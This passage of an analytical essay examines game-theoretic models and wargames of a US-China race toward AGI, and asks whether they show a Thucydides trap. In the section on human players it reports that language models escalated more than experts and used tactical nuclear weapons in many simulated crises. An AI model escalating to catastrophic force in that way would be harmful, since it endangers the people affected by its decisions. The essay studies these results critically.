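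Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round. If each country must keep to one strategy throughout, restraint can be stable even in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as it brings better returns in the meantime than racing ahead alone. With a shared loss of 10, those returns must be higher by about 0.9 per round if the chance of AGI each round is one in ten, and by 8 if it is one in two. An agreement that works while AGI seems distant could therefore fail once both governments think it is close.

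The model is seriously limited as evidence about the Thucydides trap because neither country can attack. Instability between great powers appears only as one of the dangers included in c, so the model cannot show when a country that is losing the race would choose war. The two countries are also identical and share the same beliefs, so neither is a rising or ruling power.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, comes closer to the question because its model includes sabotage between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in a single round both countries choose sabotage. Adding AGI-based "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. Repeating the game also makes it less stable, whereas repetition can support restraint in the model by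 Abraham and colleagues. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. In both models, restraint depends on fear of a shared catastrophe, so a government that fears its rival much more than it fears AI would have little reason to hold back.

### What human players add

Human players, like real leaders, can be frightened, misread a briefing or reject its premise. Their choices can also be used to check the models. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. In Payne's own tournament, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. No state has used one in a real crisis since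 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or that the world may have been lucky.

Preventive attacks occur in games with human players. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the main participants in an AI race, including the American and Chinese governments. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. They have also seen players disrupt the supply of chips. In their games, this slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

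An earlier experiment found no such fear. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran crisis games for its study *Algorithmic Stability* with people who had worked in national security for at least ten years. The researchers randomly varied how advanced the rival's AI was, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategies. The two results are compatible if players fear a rival's AI only when they expect it to be decisive. People in 2023 had less reason to expect that than people do now.

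Human games have their own distortions. League and Dawson point out that these games push players to act, when real governments often wait, and that players' backgrounds affect the results in ways that are hard to control for. A team might also need several months to run dozens of games with people, but only a few hours to run hundreds with models.

The rate of conflict in any of these games is weak evidence of the rate in the world, because the rate in a game depends on which scenarios the designer includes. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne gave it more games with deadlines than without, which is why its overall rate was as high as 64 percent.

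Comparisons between versions of the same game are more informative. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one crisis with one model, changing only whether the players have assigned goals and whether they choose from a menu. Researchers could test the Thucydides trap similarly by running a crisis with and without a power shift, and with and without the warning that the opportunity will not return. If the shift mattered only with the warning, the danger would lie in the belief that time is short. The experiment could not show how many governments hold that belief.
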